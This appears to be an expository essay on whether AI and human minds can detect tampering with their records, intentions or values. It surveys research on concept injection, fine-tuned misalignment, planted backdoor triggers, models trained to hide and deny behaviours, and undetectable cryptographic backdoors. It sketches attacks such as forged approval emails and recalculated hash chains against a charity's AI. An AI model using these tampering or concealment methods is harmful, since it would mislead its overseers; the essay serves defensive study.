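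So Llama-3.1-70B has at least two ways of responding to foreign text, and its explicit report appears not to use the one based on surprise. If an attacker overwrites the stored plan, the model may report that the words are its own while its predictions still show surprise. An outsider who could measure those predictions might then find evidence missing from the model's report. This separation could also help explain why Napa and colleagues found no advantage for a model's own reasoning, although they tested different models and did not measure entropy.

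### Planting a matching intention

Lindsey found a way to make Claude models accept words they had not written as their own. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

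Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but injected the concept "bread" into the model's activations while it read the original sentence, before the inserted answer. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. It sometimes claimed to have meant the word, and invented a reason why the sentence had made it think of bread. In one example it gave its reason confidently. In another it called its reason bizarre and backed away from it, though Lindsey did not count that as disowning the word.

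He repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and used two controls. In one, he injected an unrelated concept to separate the effect of a matching intention from the effect of any disturbance. In the other, he injected the matching concept after the inserted word, while the model read the question about whether it had meant to say that word. This did not make the model accept the word. Whether the model accepted "bread" depended on whether the concept had been active before the answer, when a real intention to say it would have formed.

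The effect was strongest a little over halfway through the model, whereas his injected-thought experiment worked best about two thirds of the way through. The model therefore probably uses different mechanisms to recognize an injected thought and to decide whether it meant what it said, so a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

The model's comparison resembles the check available to Orseau and Ring's agent, which works out what it would have done and looks for recorded actions that don't match. If an attacker changes only the answer, the activations from the original sentence still point to a different word. Planting "bread" in those earlier activations as well gives the false answer a matching cause, so the comparison no longer reveals the tampering.

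In this attack, the comparison can work correctly and still give the wrong verdict. Suppose 95% of the mind's genuine statements match its stored intentions, but only 10% of crude insertions do. If the mind initially puts the probability of tampering at 50%, a match should lower it to about 10%. If the attacker plants intentions so well that 95% of insertions match, the probability should stay at 50%. A mind that doesn't know about the planting will still lower it to about 10%, so the check makes it more confident that a forged statement is genuine.

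An attacker who can write only text can't inject a concept directly, but may not need to, because changing the words a model has read can change the intentions it forms from them. In the test with haggis, the inserted opening was suspicious because the request mentioned only "a food". If the attacker also changed the request to "Describe haggis", the same opening would seem natural. For the £5,000 invoice, the attacker could add an email from the second trustee approving the payment and write the mind's agreement beneath it. The mind could correctly conclude that it would have agreed after reading such an email, even though the trustee never sent one.

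## Evidence on whether language models can tell that their trained values were changed

Further training changes the model itself, so it affects every later conversation, while an altered transcript affects only one. Training also leaves no false record to find.

Further training, or fine-tuning, changes a model's weights, which otherwise stay fixed while it runs. For each example, a program calculates how probable the model makes the desired answer, then changes the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. After thousands of examples, the model has new dispositions, such as a tendency to take risks or to flatter. Often the program instead leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights whose output is added to that of the original layers.

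If the charity's mind runs on a language model, an attacker could fine-tune it on examples of invoices paid after one approval. Experiments that fine-tune language models are the closest available test of edited values, because whatever values a language model has are largely dispositions stored in its weights. The test is imperfect, since many of these experiments train in habits that hardly count as values, such as cooking without butter.

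After fine-tuning, the mind might correctly report that it pays invoices with one approval but not know that it used to require two. To know that, it needs information about how it behaved before. Fine-tuning leaves no copy of the old dispositions inside the new ones, so this information has to come from the mind's diary, general knowledge of how such minds behave, or a record that someone else kept.

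### Models that describe what training did to them

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of a policy, such as writing insecure code or making high-risk decisions, without ever stating the policy. According to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), the models could later describe the policy without seeing any examples of it at that point. This is evidence that a model can describe its present disposition, but a model that calls itself a risk-taker has not reported that it used to be cautious.

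Vaugrante and colleagues came closer to testing a change in values. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Both kinds of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse the effect by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

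At each stage they measured behavior with 320 provocative prompts, counting the most harmful of ten responses to each. They also asked the models to rate themselves, for example as harmless or harmful, in four different formats. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and these are the averages over the three sizes:

| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
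| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models' measured harmfulness was 0.07. A broader self-rating, which also covered honesty, helpfulness and other traits, averaged 0.04 for the original models, 0.53 for the misaligned ones and 0.19 after realignment.

The self-ratings clearly changed with the training, but a model that has learned to answer trivia questions wrongly might also answer "Are you harmless?" wrongly. Training it on correct answers would then restore the usual reply whether or not its behavior had recovered. That would fit the second row of the table, where the models rated themselves much better than they behaved, though the gap came mainly from the two smaller model sizes. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned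 without examining themselves. The results for code are harder to explain this way because that training contained no wrong answers to ordinary questions, but the effect there was also weaker.

Even if the self-ratings are genuine, they describe only present dispositions. The researchers knew the score had risen from 0.04 to 0.53 because they had kept the earlier score, but the misaligned model had only its present self-rating. It might infer that it had been changed, since companies rarely release assistants that call themselves harmful, but the researchers didn't ask it to. The inference would also fail for a realigned model, because its self-rating would be low even though researchers had changed its weights twice.

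A misaligned model can rate itself as harmful only if it still recognizes harm. An attacker who also changes the standards a mind uses to judge itself can make it approve of its new values, and then it can describe them accurately without seeing anything wrong.

### Whether the description is about the model at all

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behavior better than that of AI systems in general. They used nine evaluations of traits such as bias, flattery and lying under pressure. One measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, and whether the model could predict in which school subjects it would do this most. They scored predictions by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship.

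When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behavior. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. Their predictions of what "capable AI agents in general" would do matched their own behavior just as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched it better, at 0.35. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at reporting on themselves than smaller ones, though the data don't rule out a small improvement.

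These results are compatible with the self-ratings of the misaligned GPT-4.1 models, because Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions that differed greatly in overall harmfulness, while Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a given model would behave worse. The charity's mind might be able to report that it had become reckless but not which invoices it would now pay. An attacker who wants one invoice paid needs only a narrow change, the kind that these self-reports describe least accurately.

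A self-description that comes mostly from general knowledge of AI assistants can stay the same when the model changes. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behavior. The models learned to predict the recorded behavior, but the training also changed how they behaved, so each partly described how it had behaved before.

An old self-description that survives an edit could in principle serve as a baseline for detecting the change. If the charity's mind insisted that it always required two approvals and then paid with one, the mismatch would be only weak evidence of an edit, because models describe their own behavior inaccurately even when nobody has tampered with them.

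General knowledge can also fail as a baseline, because training that changes a disposition may change that knowledge too. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The training never stated this rule. One version learned by imitating recipes that used substitutes, and another was rewarded for leaving the ingredients out. The share of dishes for which the model avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%.

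The trained model rarely mentioned the five ingredients it had learned to avoid. When asked what a traditional chef would use that it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five after imitation training and 0.07 after reward training. The untrained model, which had not learned to avoid them, named 0.48.

One reason is that the model's answers about chefs had also changed. Before training, it included at least one of the five ingredients in 93% of the traditional dishes it described. That fell to 36% after training by imitation and 14% after training with rewards. If editing the charity's mind had the same effect, the mind might answer that most charities pay invoices on one approval, and its own rule would seem ordinary.

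Agarwal also told the model that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which ones. The untrained model named at least one of the five in 65% of its answers, and the trained versions did so in about 19%. As a test for tampering, this question would have a detection rate of about 19% and a false-positive rate of 65%. The untrained model probably named ingredients so often because the question states the training as a fact, and the model answers as if it were true. These results come from one small model and one harmless subject, but they show that a leading question can easily get a model to report training it never had.

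### Finding a hidden trigger

A disposition is harder for a model to report if it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. A model with this kind of backdoor behaves normally the rest of the time. For example, an attacker could train the charity's mind to demand two approvals for every invoice except those that contain a certain reference number.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, planted five backdoors in small open models and tested whether the models could name the triggers that activated these backdoors. One backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and another made it write insecure code. The researchers scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 to 1. No model scored above 0.008.

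Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the reversal curse, the tendency of models that have learned "A leads to B" to fail when asked what leads to B. A backdoored model has learned that the trigger leads to misbehavior, but the question asks what leads to the misbehavior. Betley and colleagues had found the same failure and improved results in large models by adding reversed examples to the training. Shen and colleagues examined this remedy closely in two smaller models, where the score stayed below 0.05 even with 200 guesses.

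They did much better with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs:

1. The model proposes a trigger.
2. A program adds the proposal to ten requests and gives them to a frozen copy of the backdoored model.
3. Another model judges how often the copy misbehaves.
4. The proposal earns a higher reward the more often it works, with a bonus for being short.

After this training, the average scores for the five backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. For four of them, success came suddenly, in one case within about 20 training steps. Retraining the model to behave well when the discovered triggers were present cut the success rate of one attack from 79% to 5%.

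The models learned something closer to experimenting on themselves than to remembering an edit. The prompt told them what the backdoor would do and required exactly one trigger as an answer, so we can't tell from the scores whether an untampered model would also have named one. The training also relied on a frozen copy and a judge, which belong to the trusted part. A phrase can also work as a trigger without anyone having planted it. The coding model found many natural phrases that made it write insecure code, although the attack had not used them. The charity's mind could run the same experiment with invoices and discover that some wording gets around its two-trustee rule, without learning whether an attacker or a mistake by its developers caused the weakness.

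### Adapters that report a change

Another approach is to train the ability to report changes and add it to a model from outside. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning taught it, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *Introspection Adapters* by giving hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B different known behaviors and training a single adapter that made each copy describe its own.

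Researchers tested an adapter on 56 models that others had trained to hide a worrying behavior and to deny it when asked. With the adapter attached, 50 of the models described their behavior correctly at least once. But the adapter also made models claim behaviors they did not have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. For example, two models that did underperform on purpose reported doing so in 33.0% of their responses, but models with other hidden behaviors also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. If the probability that a model was trained to underperform on purpose starts at 50%, one such report raises it only to about 68%.

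Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether it matters when a behavior enters the model. When two hidden behaviors were added after the adapter's training, the models reported them 22% and 26% of the time. When the same behaviors were already in the adapter's starting model, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. The adapter therefore seems to respond partly to differences from its starting model, which makes an attacker who tampers with that model before the adapter is trained harder to catch. However, the comparison covers only two behaviors and uses differently trained adapters, which may explain some of the drop.

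The most direct test of whether a model can report a change is *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website, most of them trained for ordinary purposes, and used 1,523 test prompts to measure whether each had become safer or riskier than the model it came from. They trained adapters to report these shifts in 13 categories, such as violence and cybercrime. The adapters generalized to new models and to new categories.

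The researchers' best design receives the outputs of the original weights and the fine-tuning as two separate inputs. This works because these models store their fine-tuning as an add-on, which keeps the original weights available for comparison. An attacker who merged the two and deleted the original weights would remove that baseline. The researchers also got the correct answers for training by testing both versions from outside.

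Retraining may leave signs in a model's weights that can be detected without comparing them to the original weights. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes a program that reads a model's weights and classifies it as fine-tuned or not. It was right 86% of the time on tiny models trained on Shakespeare, half of which had received further training on Wikipedia. If its error rate is the same for fine-tuned and unmodified models, and the prior probability of tampering is 1 in 1,000, a positive result raises that probability to about 0.6%. Such a program also has to learn from thousands of labeled examples, and a language model does not normally receive its own weights as input.

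An attacker can also target the self-report. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that a very small adapter is enough to produce self-awareness of a trained behavior, and that adding a single vector to the model's activations reproduces nearly all of the adapter's effect. Self-awareness that is so easy to add may be just as easy to suppress. Ordinary training can also suppress self-reports, as shown by the models that denied their hidden behaviors until Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter.

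### Backdoors that no efficient check can find

Better training might improve all these checks, but no efficient check can find certain backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two results about an attacker who trains a model for someone else.

Their first result applies to any model, but it hides the change only from observers who are limited to giving the model inputs and seeing its outputs. The attacker makes the model respond differently to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding such an input without the key would amount to forging a signature. The result therefore assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as most cryptographers believe.

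The second result holds even against observers who can read the whole model and its training data. It covers a simpler family of models, which transform their input using randomly chosen numbers and then learn only how to weigh the results. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but rigs the random numbers. For one standard method in this family, telling a rigged model from an unrigged one would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible. A similar proof for simple networks with a random layer assumes that another problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

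An inside check is subject to the same limit. Suppose a mind of this second kind had an efficient check that could detect the backdoor. An outsider with a full description of the mind could copy it, run the check on the copy and read the verdict. That would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. So for every efficient check, with detection rate d and false-positive rate f:

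d ≤ f + ε

Here ε becomes negligible as the attacker uses larger keys or models. This bound depends on how much the mind can compute, whereas the earlier bound of this form depended on how much tampered and untampered states differ statistically.

The second theorem doesn't cover language models, so it doesn't rule out a chatbot finding a backdoor by examining its own weights. But a mind that checks itself only by trying out sample invoices is in the same position as the observer in the first result, whatever kind of model it runs on.

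Fine-tuning on altered examples, the method behind most of the experiments above, cannot create a backdoor this strong. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers. If 10,000 labeled examples teach the attacker's model to recognize triggers, a defender who trains another model on 10,000 such examples can teach it to recognize them too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

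Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. When one secret position determined whether a list was a trigger, the attackers' models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither group did better than chance. The attackers' models had memorized many of their training examples without learning the rule.

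The defender in this argument needs examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. The charity's mind would have to collect them from past frauds or find them by experiment, as the models of Shen and colleagues did. The result also concerns identifying the trigger, not noticing that one exists, and it does not apply to attackers who write to the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 design by Draguns and colleagues that builds a cryptographic test into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots. Someone could read every weight and still be unable to work out what sets off the backdoor.

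### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) showed how to remove certain backdoors without first detecting them, so even an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be made harmless. Kaneko describes this approach as the natural response when a defender can't obtain examples of the trigger.

One version disguises each question. Suppose the charity's mind uses a large program to calculate a weighted total, f(x), from the figures x on an invoice, and an attacker has made the program return a wrong total for certain invoices. The mind picks a list of random numbers, r, and runs the program twice, once on x + r and once on r. For a weighted total:

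f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

If the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, x + r looks completely random, so the program never receives the invoice that would set off the backdoor. If the program is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each pair of runs gives a wrong total at most 2% of the time. If the mind repeats the procedure 11 times and takes the majority answer, its chance of error is below one in ten million, though it doesn't learn whether there was a backdoor.

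This method resists tampering without detecting it. Like the trusted routine that disguised networks, it works only if the routine itself is free of tampering, and it doesn't determine whether one trustee's approval should be enough. The mind must also know what kind of formula the correct answers follow.

For a value, the mind's developers could instead retrain the mind to require two approvals, without first checking whether anyone had changed the rule. Retraining may not remove a hidden trigger, since Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that some backdoors survive safety training. Someone must also decide which rule is right. If the developers have no sealed record of the mind's earlier behavior and ask the mind itself, it will recommend its current rule.

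## Human evidence: altered choices, altered notes and lost insight

Psychologists can secretly alter the evidence of what someone chose or wrote down, though they can't edit a person's memory the way researchers edit a language model's activations. People often accept the altered version, and sometimes their opinions and memories change to match it. Brain injuries provide a different kind of evidence, because they can cause a change and also damage the ability to notice it.

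### Swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table, and on some trials the participant picked it up and explained the choice. For 3 of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand and a card hidden behind the visible ones to give the participant the photograph they had rejected.

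The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because it was performed clumsily. The other participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. In an interview afterward, the researchers asked increasingly specific questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who had suspected something pick out the swapped photographs. Even counting these later claims, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. If the interview had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, it would have added only one detected swap.

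Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the photograph in their hand, such as the woman's dark hair, when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. Raters who didn't know which photographs were swapped found the explanations for swapped and genuine choices equally detailed, emotional and confident.

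Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have noticed such a swap. Anyone who overestimates how often a check detects tampering will be too reassured when it finds none.

The participants may have missed the swaps because they weren't paying attention. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers tracked the eyes of 18 people, who looked at the faces both before and after choosing but noticed only 37% of the swaps. Looking at a face is different from checking whether it is the right one, though, and Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if their task had been to look for them. The experiment therefore measures how often people notice a change when they don't suspect one.

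### Altered answers to moral questions

People may not care much which stranger's face they prefer. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether to forbid large-scale government monitoring of email.

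Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding the monitoring now seemed to strongly agree with permitting it. The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

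Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, usually as soon as they read them. But 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first said. Participants accepted fewer reversals when their original answers were stronger, but they still accepted 31% when their original rating was at the end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than others.

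Almost nobody who corrected an answer suspected a trick. They assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. They resisted the tampering without detecting it, so they had no reason to check their other answers. Language models made up similarly innocent explanations for words a program had inserted.

Participants might also have noticed the reversals but been too polite to mention them. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by telling participants that they had no time limit and would not be judged for their opinions. Anyone who noticed could also say they had misread, without accusing anybody. After revealing the trick, the researchers asked again whether participants had suspected anything, which gave embarrassed participants a reason to say yes. Some may still have kept quiet, so the true rate of noticing may be somewhat higher. But politeness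 doesn't explain why so many participants argued convincingly for the opposite of the view they had originally given.

### From a false answer to a new opinion

Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked 162 people how they intended to vote and what they thought about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favored the other side and stuck it over the original. This changed an average of 6.8 of their 12 answers.

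When the experimenter asked participants to explain some of these altered answers, they corrected 22% of them. Only one person suspected that the researchers had changed her answers. The experimenter then added up the answers in front of the participants, and 92% accepted a total that put them on the opposite side from where they started.

The researchers asked about voting intentions again at the end. On a 100-point scale, participants with altered answers had moved an average of 15.9 points toward the false total, while 47 people with unaltered answers had moved an average of 1.7 points toward their real total. One in ten participants with altered answers had switched sides, and another 19% had gone from a clear preference to being undecided. The researchers counted 48% as open to changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment.

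Some participants accepted the false total but didn't change how they meant to vote. About half of them mentioned their political identity or how they had voted before. The experimenter hadn't altered either of these, so the participants had independent evidence of what they believed, even though they didn't realize the answer sheet was false.

The experimenter changed only a sheet of paper, and the participants changed their own views by working out why they might have given those answers. An attacker might therefore be able to change a mind's values without any access to them. For example, someone who can write only to the charity mind's diary could add false entries saying that it had accepted one trustee's approval on several occasions, then ask it to explain its reasons. If it reacted as these participants did, it might persuade itself to adopt the new rule.

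In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes last. They altered people's answers to political questions, then asked the participants to rate the same issues again later in the session and after a week. A week later, the ratings were still shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was larger among people who had been asked to argue for those answers. In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg also concludes that inventing reasons plays an important part in changing people's attitudes.

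Other researchers have replicated choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped, in a variety of areas, according to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014). The effect of these swaps on voting is less certain. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered people's political answers in Argentina, both in person and online, and voting intentions did not change. *Depolarizing American voters* describes experiments in the United States in which false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

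The participants in Argentina were less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they didn't notice the change. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. If they are right, people can have some evidence of a change without it reaching their explicit judgment, much as language models assigned low probability to foreign words that their responses didn't mention. But the difference in confidence could also arise if people mainly notice changes to answers they feel sure about, because the unnoticed changes would then tend to involve answers they were already less sure about.

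### Altered notes

Otto, the man who keeps his memories in a notebook, could be misled if someone else wrote in it. *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that put University of Waterloo students in a similar situation. The students heard a list of about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a computer file. The researcher then turned off their screen while they counted backward by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file reappeared, they used it to write down the words they had heard. The researcher left the file unchanged for the first three lists, so the students had reason to trust it. On the fourth list, the researcher added a word to the file while they were counting.

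All 72 students in the first experiment wrote down the added word. Some may have just copied it from the file, because 19 reported 0% confidence that they had heard it. But when the word was in the middle of the list, average confidence was 79%. The researchers then said they might have added a word and asked the students to pick it out. Only 28% chose correctly when it was in the middle and 53% when it was at the top, compared with about 5% for guessing.

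In an experiment, researchers asked 120 students about each word separately while the file was available. Students accepted the added word about 78% of the time and genuine words 98% of the time. Treating a rejection as an alarm gives a detection rate of about 22% and a false-positive rate of about 2%. Each list had about 20 genuine words and one added word, so a rejected word had only slightly more than a one in three chance of being the added one.

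Even students who accepted the added word may have processed it differently. When it was in the middle of the list, they took about 1.6 seconds to accept it, compared with 1.1 seconds for a genuine word in the same position. The difference was less clear for words at the top.

The false word also entered the students' own memories. The researchers took the file away and asked which words had been on the last list:

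| Word | Accepted from memory, 40 students | Accepted from memory, 120 students |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 66% | 70% |
| Added to the file | 60% | about 48% |
| Completely new | 2.5% | 4% |

Reading an altered record can therefore destroy the evidence that would expose it. Before the students opened the file, their memories could have contradicted it. Afterward, many of their memories matched it, so comparing the two would have made the false word look genuine.

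Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, looked for ways to make people more likely to notice. In two online experiments with 160 people each, participants typed lists of words and later saw their saved lists again, with a word added. They had to report only the words they believed were genuine. In the first experiment, half the participants learned that the researchers had tampered with their previous list. In the second, half were told that they wouldn't have their saved list during the test, although they did get it. The table shows how often participants left out the added word and the genuine word just before it:

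| What participants had been told | Left out the added word | Left out the genuine word |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier tampering | 42% | 12% |
| The previous list had an added word | 59% | 10% |
| They would have the saved list | 34% | 6% |
| They would not have the saved list | 56% | 9% |

Both changes helped people tell false words from genuine ones, and didn't just make them suspicious of every word. But even people who knew about the earlier tampering accepted the new false word 41% of the time.

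People who don't expect to have their notes may try harder to remember, which would give them something to compare the notes with. Another possibility, suggested by Pereira and colleagues, is that participants became suspicious when they were given a list they had been told they wouldn't have.

The charity's mind relies on the second trustee as an outside anchor, but she may keep notes too. If the attacker adds a false approval to her notes, she may read it there, confirm it over the phone, and later remember giving it. She would be a better anchor if she said what she remembered before opening her notes.

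All these experiments made small changes, mostly to things that participants had no special reason to remember. None edited a person's whole past or a deeply held value, so their detection rates don't apply to larger tampering. A larger change might be easier to notice because it would contradict more of what the person remembers, or harder because it would leave fewer intact memories to contradict it.

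### When the checker is damaged

Healthy people can usually find a change once someone tells them where to look, but some people with brain injuries can't. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the term *anosognosia* in 1914 for patients who didn't know that one side of their body was paralyzed. In a related condition, Anton's syndrome, some people blinded by damage to the visual areas of the brain insist that they can still see.

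Unawareness of paralysis is common soon after a stroke but often goes away. Vocat and colleagues (2010) followed 58 patients who had weakness or paralysis after a stroke in the right half of the brain. About 32% were unaware of it after three days, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. Estimates from other studies vary widely, partly because researchers use different definitions. Baier and Karnath (2005) found that many patients classed as mildly unaware had mentioned another symptom first and readily acknowledged their weakness when asked.

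A patient with anosognosia who can't lift an arm may say that the arm is tired or arthritic, or claim to have lifted it. Some say the arm belongs to someone else. Patients with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but deny it, may blame dim lighting or the wrong glasses when they bump into furniture. Both kinds of patients can otherwise reason fairly normally, and each excuse might be plausible on its own. But the excuses keep them from putting the evidence together, even when a doctor points to the motionless arm.

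Some patients may deny their disability because it is too upsetting to accept, but this doesn't explain why some deny one serious disability while admitting another. The condition also seems to be more common after damage to the right half of the brain than the left, although left-sided damage can impair language and make unawareness harder to test.

Another explanation is based on how the brain monitors movement. When a healthy person decides to raise an arm, the brain predicts what the movement will feel like and compares the prediction with what happens. A patient who still forms the intention and the prediction but can't register the mismatch may feel as if the arm has moved. Fotopoulou and colleagues (2008) tested this by showing paralyzed patients a lifelike rubber hand presented as their own. When the hand stayed still, the four patients with anosognosia were more likely to miss this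 if they had intended to move it than if they had expected someone else to move it or had expected no movement. Four paralyzed patients without anosognosia did not show this pattern.

The comparison in Lindsey's experiment failed in a similar way, when a planted intention led a language model to accept as its own a word it hadn't written. In both cases, an intention counted as evidence that an action had happened.

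But losing the feeling of paralysis can't be the whole explanation, because many patients who lose feeling in an arm can still see that it doesn't move and conclude that it is paralyzed. Davies, Davies and Coltheart (2005) therefore propose that one problem prevents the patient from experiencing the paralysis directly, and a second prevents them from using other evidence to correct the resulting false belief. Different patients may have different combinations of problems, so a single explanation may not fit them all.

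In some patients, the information seems to be present but unavailable. Cappa and colleagues reported in 1987 that putting cold water in a patient's left ear, which stimulates the balance system, could temporarily restore awareness. In 1995, Ramachandran described a woman who admitted after this treatment that her arm was paralyzed and had been for days. Hours later, she denied the paralysis again and misremembered what she had said. Her case resembles that of the language model that could still name an injected concept after researchers had disabled much of its ability to report an injection.

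Anosognosia is good evidence that a checker can fail while much of the mind still works, and that the person may feel nothing wrong. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker, unlike a stroke, can choose what to hide and produce false records to support the person's story. Doctors can also discover anosognosia because other people can see the paralysis. If an injury made someone unaware of a subtle change in their values, doctors might never discover it.

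### Changes under brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver small electrical currents to part of the brain. It can greatly improve movement in people with Parkinson's disease, but it sometimes affects mood or personality. Someone who becomes manic may feel better than ever and see no problem, so relatives may notice the change first.

Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a 62-year-old Dutch man whose deep brain stimulation relieved his severe Parkinson's symptoms but made him manic. He behaved recklessly and had no insight into his condition, and his doctors couldn't find a setting that helped his movement without causing mania. When they turned the stimulator off, his insight returned, but he was confined to bed. The doctors judged him competent in that state, and he chose to keep the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital. Some people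 with recurring mental illness similarly write advance directives for episodes when they expect to lose insight.

The man could judge the change only because it was reversible. His doctors could turn off the stimulator and consult him in something close to his earlier state. A mind whose values have been overwritten can't be returned to its earlier state unless somebody has kept a copy of that state.

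Lewis and colleagues (2015) interviewed people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers before and after this kind of surgery. About a quarter of the patients thought their personality had changed, while 44% of the caregivers thought the patient's had. The caregivers may have seen changes that the patients missed, but they may also have been reacting to the illness, to changes in medication, or to living with someone who had suddenly become more active. The difference doesn't show which group was right or which noticed first.

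These patients agreed to the surgery and nobody tried to deceive them, so their cases are not tampering as defined here. But the patient still has to judge the change with the brain that the current is affecting, while a caregiver can compare the patient with their memory of the patient before surgery.

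## Signed and chained memory records: what the cryptography guarantees

The students whose notes researchers had altered could check those notes only against their own memories. Cryptography offers another way to check a record. Its writer calculates a short value from it, and if the record later changes even slightly, the two will no longer match. If the attacker can't reach that value, a mind can detect the change even if it has forgotten what the record contained.

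### Chaining the diary

A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. Anyone can calculate the hash of a piece of data, but finding different data with the same hash would take more computing power than anyone has.

Suppose the charity's mind stored a separate hash with each diary record. An attacker could delete a record and its hash together and leave no trace. The mind can prevent this by combining each record with the hash before it:

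h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here h(0) is any fixed starting value. The table shows four records and what happens when an attacker changes record 2 to "Second trustee approves the payment by phone". The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 2 March: Invoice for £5,000 arrives | 4e1a | 4e1a |
| 2. 3 March: Second trustee doesn't answer the phone | b07c | 92d5 |
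| 3. 4 March: Donation of £40 arrives | 1f63 | c8e0 |
| 4. 5 March: Stamps cost £12 | d925 | 37ab |

Records 3 and 4 haven't changed, but their hashes have, because each depends on the hash before it.

If the attacker leaves the old hashes in the diary, the mind can recalculate them and find the mismatch at record 2. But H isn't secret, so the attacker can replace the last three hashes with recalculated ones. The forged chain is then as consistent as the original, and the mind can't detect the forgery by examining its own state.

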